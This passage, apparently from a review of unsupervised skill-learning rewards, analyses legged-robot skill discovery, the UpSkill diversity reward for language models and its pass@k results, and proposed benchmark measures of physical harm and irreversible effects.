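where $o_i$ is the part of the observation that discriminator $i$ receives. With 100 equally likely skills, the maximum reward is $\log 100$, or about 4.61. A single discriminator with all the inputs pays the full amount for 100 recognisable poses. With three discriminators, motionless skills all have the same velocity, so the velocity discriminator can only guess. Its contribution cancels a third of the maximum, and the agent can earn at most about 3.07 by posing. To earn more, it has to move at different speeds or in different directions.

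This result strongly supports the view that agents hold poses because poses are easy to recognise. More information made the problem worse when the discriminator could tell skills apart by joint angles alone. The result is also evidence that the problem isn't specific to URLB's simplified bodies and that using 100 skills doesn't prevent it.

To measure coverage, Cui and colleagues divided each dimension of velocity and tilt into 50 bins, counted the share of bins that the agent reached, and averaged over dimensions. Joint positions didn't count, so an agent with very varied poses could still score low. The measure also ignores combinations of dimensions, so an agent could reach all 50 bins in each of two dimensions while visiting only 50 of the 2,500 combinations. The reported 18.3% improvement over the second-best agent is relative, a rise in coverage from 49.6% to 58.7%. The results include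 no estimate of variation between seeds.

The training reward also penalised torque, collisions and bouncing. These penalties protect the robot but also encourage it to stand still, so an agent trained with only the skill reward might have moved more.

Cui and colleagues trained the skills in simulation, then ran them on a real A1 robot. They report that the skills worked reliably but give no success rate or number of falls. The test shows that these skills can work on hardware, but not that a robot could safely learn them there. All the trial and error took place in simulation, where 4,096 copies of the robot could fall without damage.

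### Skill learning in language models

Language models are much further from URLB, but researchers have begun to train them with similar rewards. Shah, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UpSkill*, wanted a model to give several different answers to the same problem. Training on correct answers can make a model repeat nearly the same solution, and then a second attempt adds little. A common measure is pass@$k$, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$,

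$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

UpSkill adds a strategy number $z$ to the start of the prompt and rewards the model for text that is more likely under that strategy than under the average of all $N$ strategies:

$$r = \sum_t \log \frac{p(y_t \mid x, z, y_{<t})}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{z'} p(y_t \mid x, z', y_{<t})}.$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $y_t$ is the next token (a word or part of a word), and $y_{<t}$ is the text so far. The model calculates all these probabilities itself, so the method doesn't need a separate discriminator.

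Shah and colleagues describe this reward as an estimate of mutual information, but it can be much larger. With five strategies, mutual information can't exceed $\log 5$, or about 1.61. A single token that only one strategy would produce adds that amount to the reward, and ten such tokens add 16.1. This happens because the formula gives all strategies equal weight at every token, even when the earlier text has revealed which one is active. The reward therefore keeps growing as answers become more different, so it is less like DIAYN's reward than its name suggests.

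In the main experiment, models trained on 2,000 school arithmetic problems were tested on 500 others with five strategies. The table gives the change in pass@5 relative to the original model.

| Model | Correctness reward | Skill reward | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5–7B | +3.8% | +5.2% | +7.0% |
| Llama 3.1–8B | +2.8% | +0.8% | +3.6% |

The skill reward improved both models even without correct answers to learn from. But on a smaller model, R1-Distilled-Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the combined reward lowered pass@5 by 9.8%, while the correctness reward alone raised it by 5.2%. The gains also didn't carry over to HumanEval, a programming test. Shah and colleagues tried several settings and left out runs in which training failed, so a typical run might gain less than the table shows.

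A simpler arithmetic experiment shows how much diversity can reduce accuracy on a single attempt. A small model trained only for correctness scored 79.3% with one attempt and the same with five, because all its attempts were alike. With the skill reward, it scored 89.7% with five attempts but only 39.0% with one. This is an improvement only if someone can check the answers and keep a correct one.

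UpSkill's results fit the idea that mutual information rewards mostly sort behaviours that a model already has. A language model has learned many ways to solve a problem from its training data, so training with the reward can link some of them to strategy numbers. An untrained robot has no comparable set of behaviours. UpSkill also usually includes a correctness reward. Given these differences, we can infer little from its success about whether DIAYN should do better on Walker, or from URLB's ranking about which reward would suit a language model.

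### Measurements that would help

Researchers have measured flips, static poses, entry into forbidden areas and the share of behaviour that a labeller considers relevant. Nearly all these measurements come from simulation, often with three to five seeds. Reward-free robots would plausibly damage themselves, break objects or hurt people, particularly if they roll or fall often. But this prediction is extrapolated from simulated behaviour, and none of these experiments measured how often such harm would occur.

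A benchmark could record harm without training on it. If $c(s_t,a_t)$ is 1 whenever the robot falls or hits something too hard, and 0 otherwise, the total cost is

$$C = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Researchers could report $C$ beside the task score, for pretraining and again after fine-tuning. The difference would show whether the task reward removes bad habits. For skill-learning agents, they should also report $C$ for each skill.

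Rare harm may not appear in a small number of episodes, just as rare failures may not appear in ten seeds. If episodes are independent, ten without harm are compatible with a harm rate as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 episodes without harm. These should come from several separately trained agents, since one safe agent doesn't show that the training method is safe.

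Measuring irreversible effects requires an environment that doesn't reset after every episode. One could let the agent act for a long time among objects that can break or get stuck, then count how many it can still use. One could also measure how often a separate policy can return everything to its starting position. These measures would help distinguish between agents that explore equally widely but differ in whether they can undo their effects.

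The most useful comparison of the families would train them all with the same learning algorithm in an environment with objects and many separate goals, such as Crafter, a survival game where the player gathers materials and makes tools. It should include agents with no pretraining and agents that act at random, because both did surprisingly well in some of the simpler tests. People could then describe randomly chosen videos of the skills without knowing which method produced them. This would be slower than counting visited squares, but it could reveal behaviors that nobody had thought to measure.
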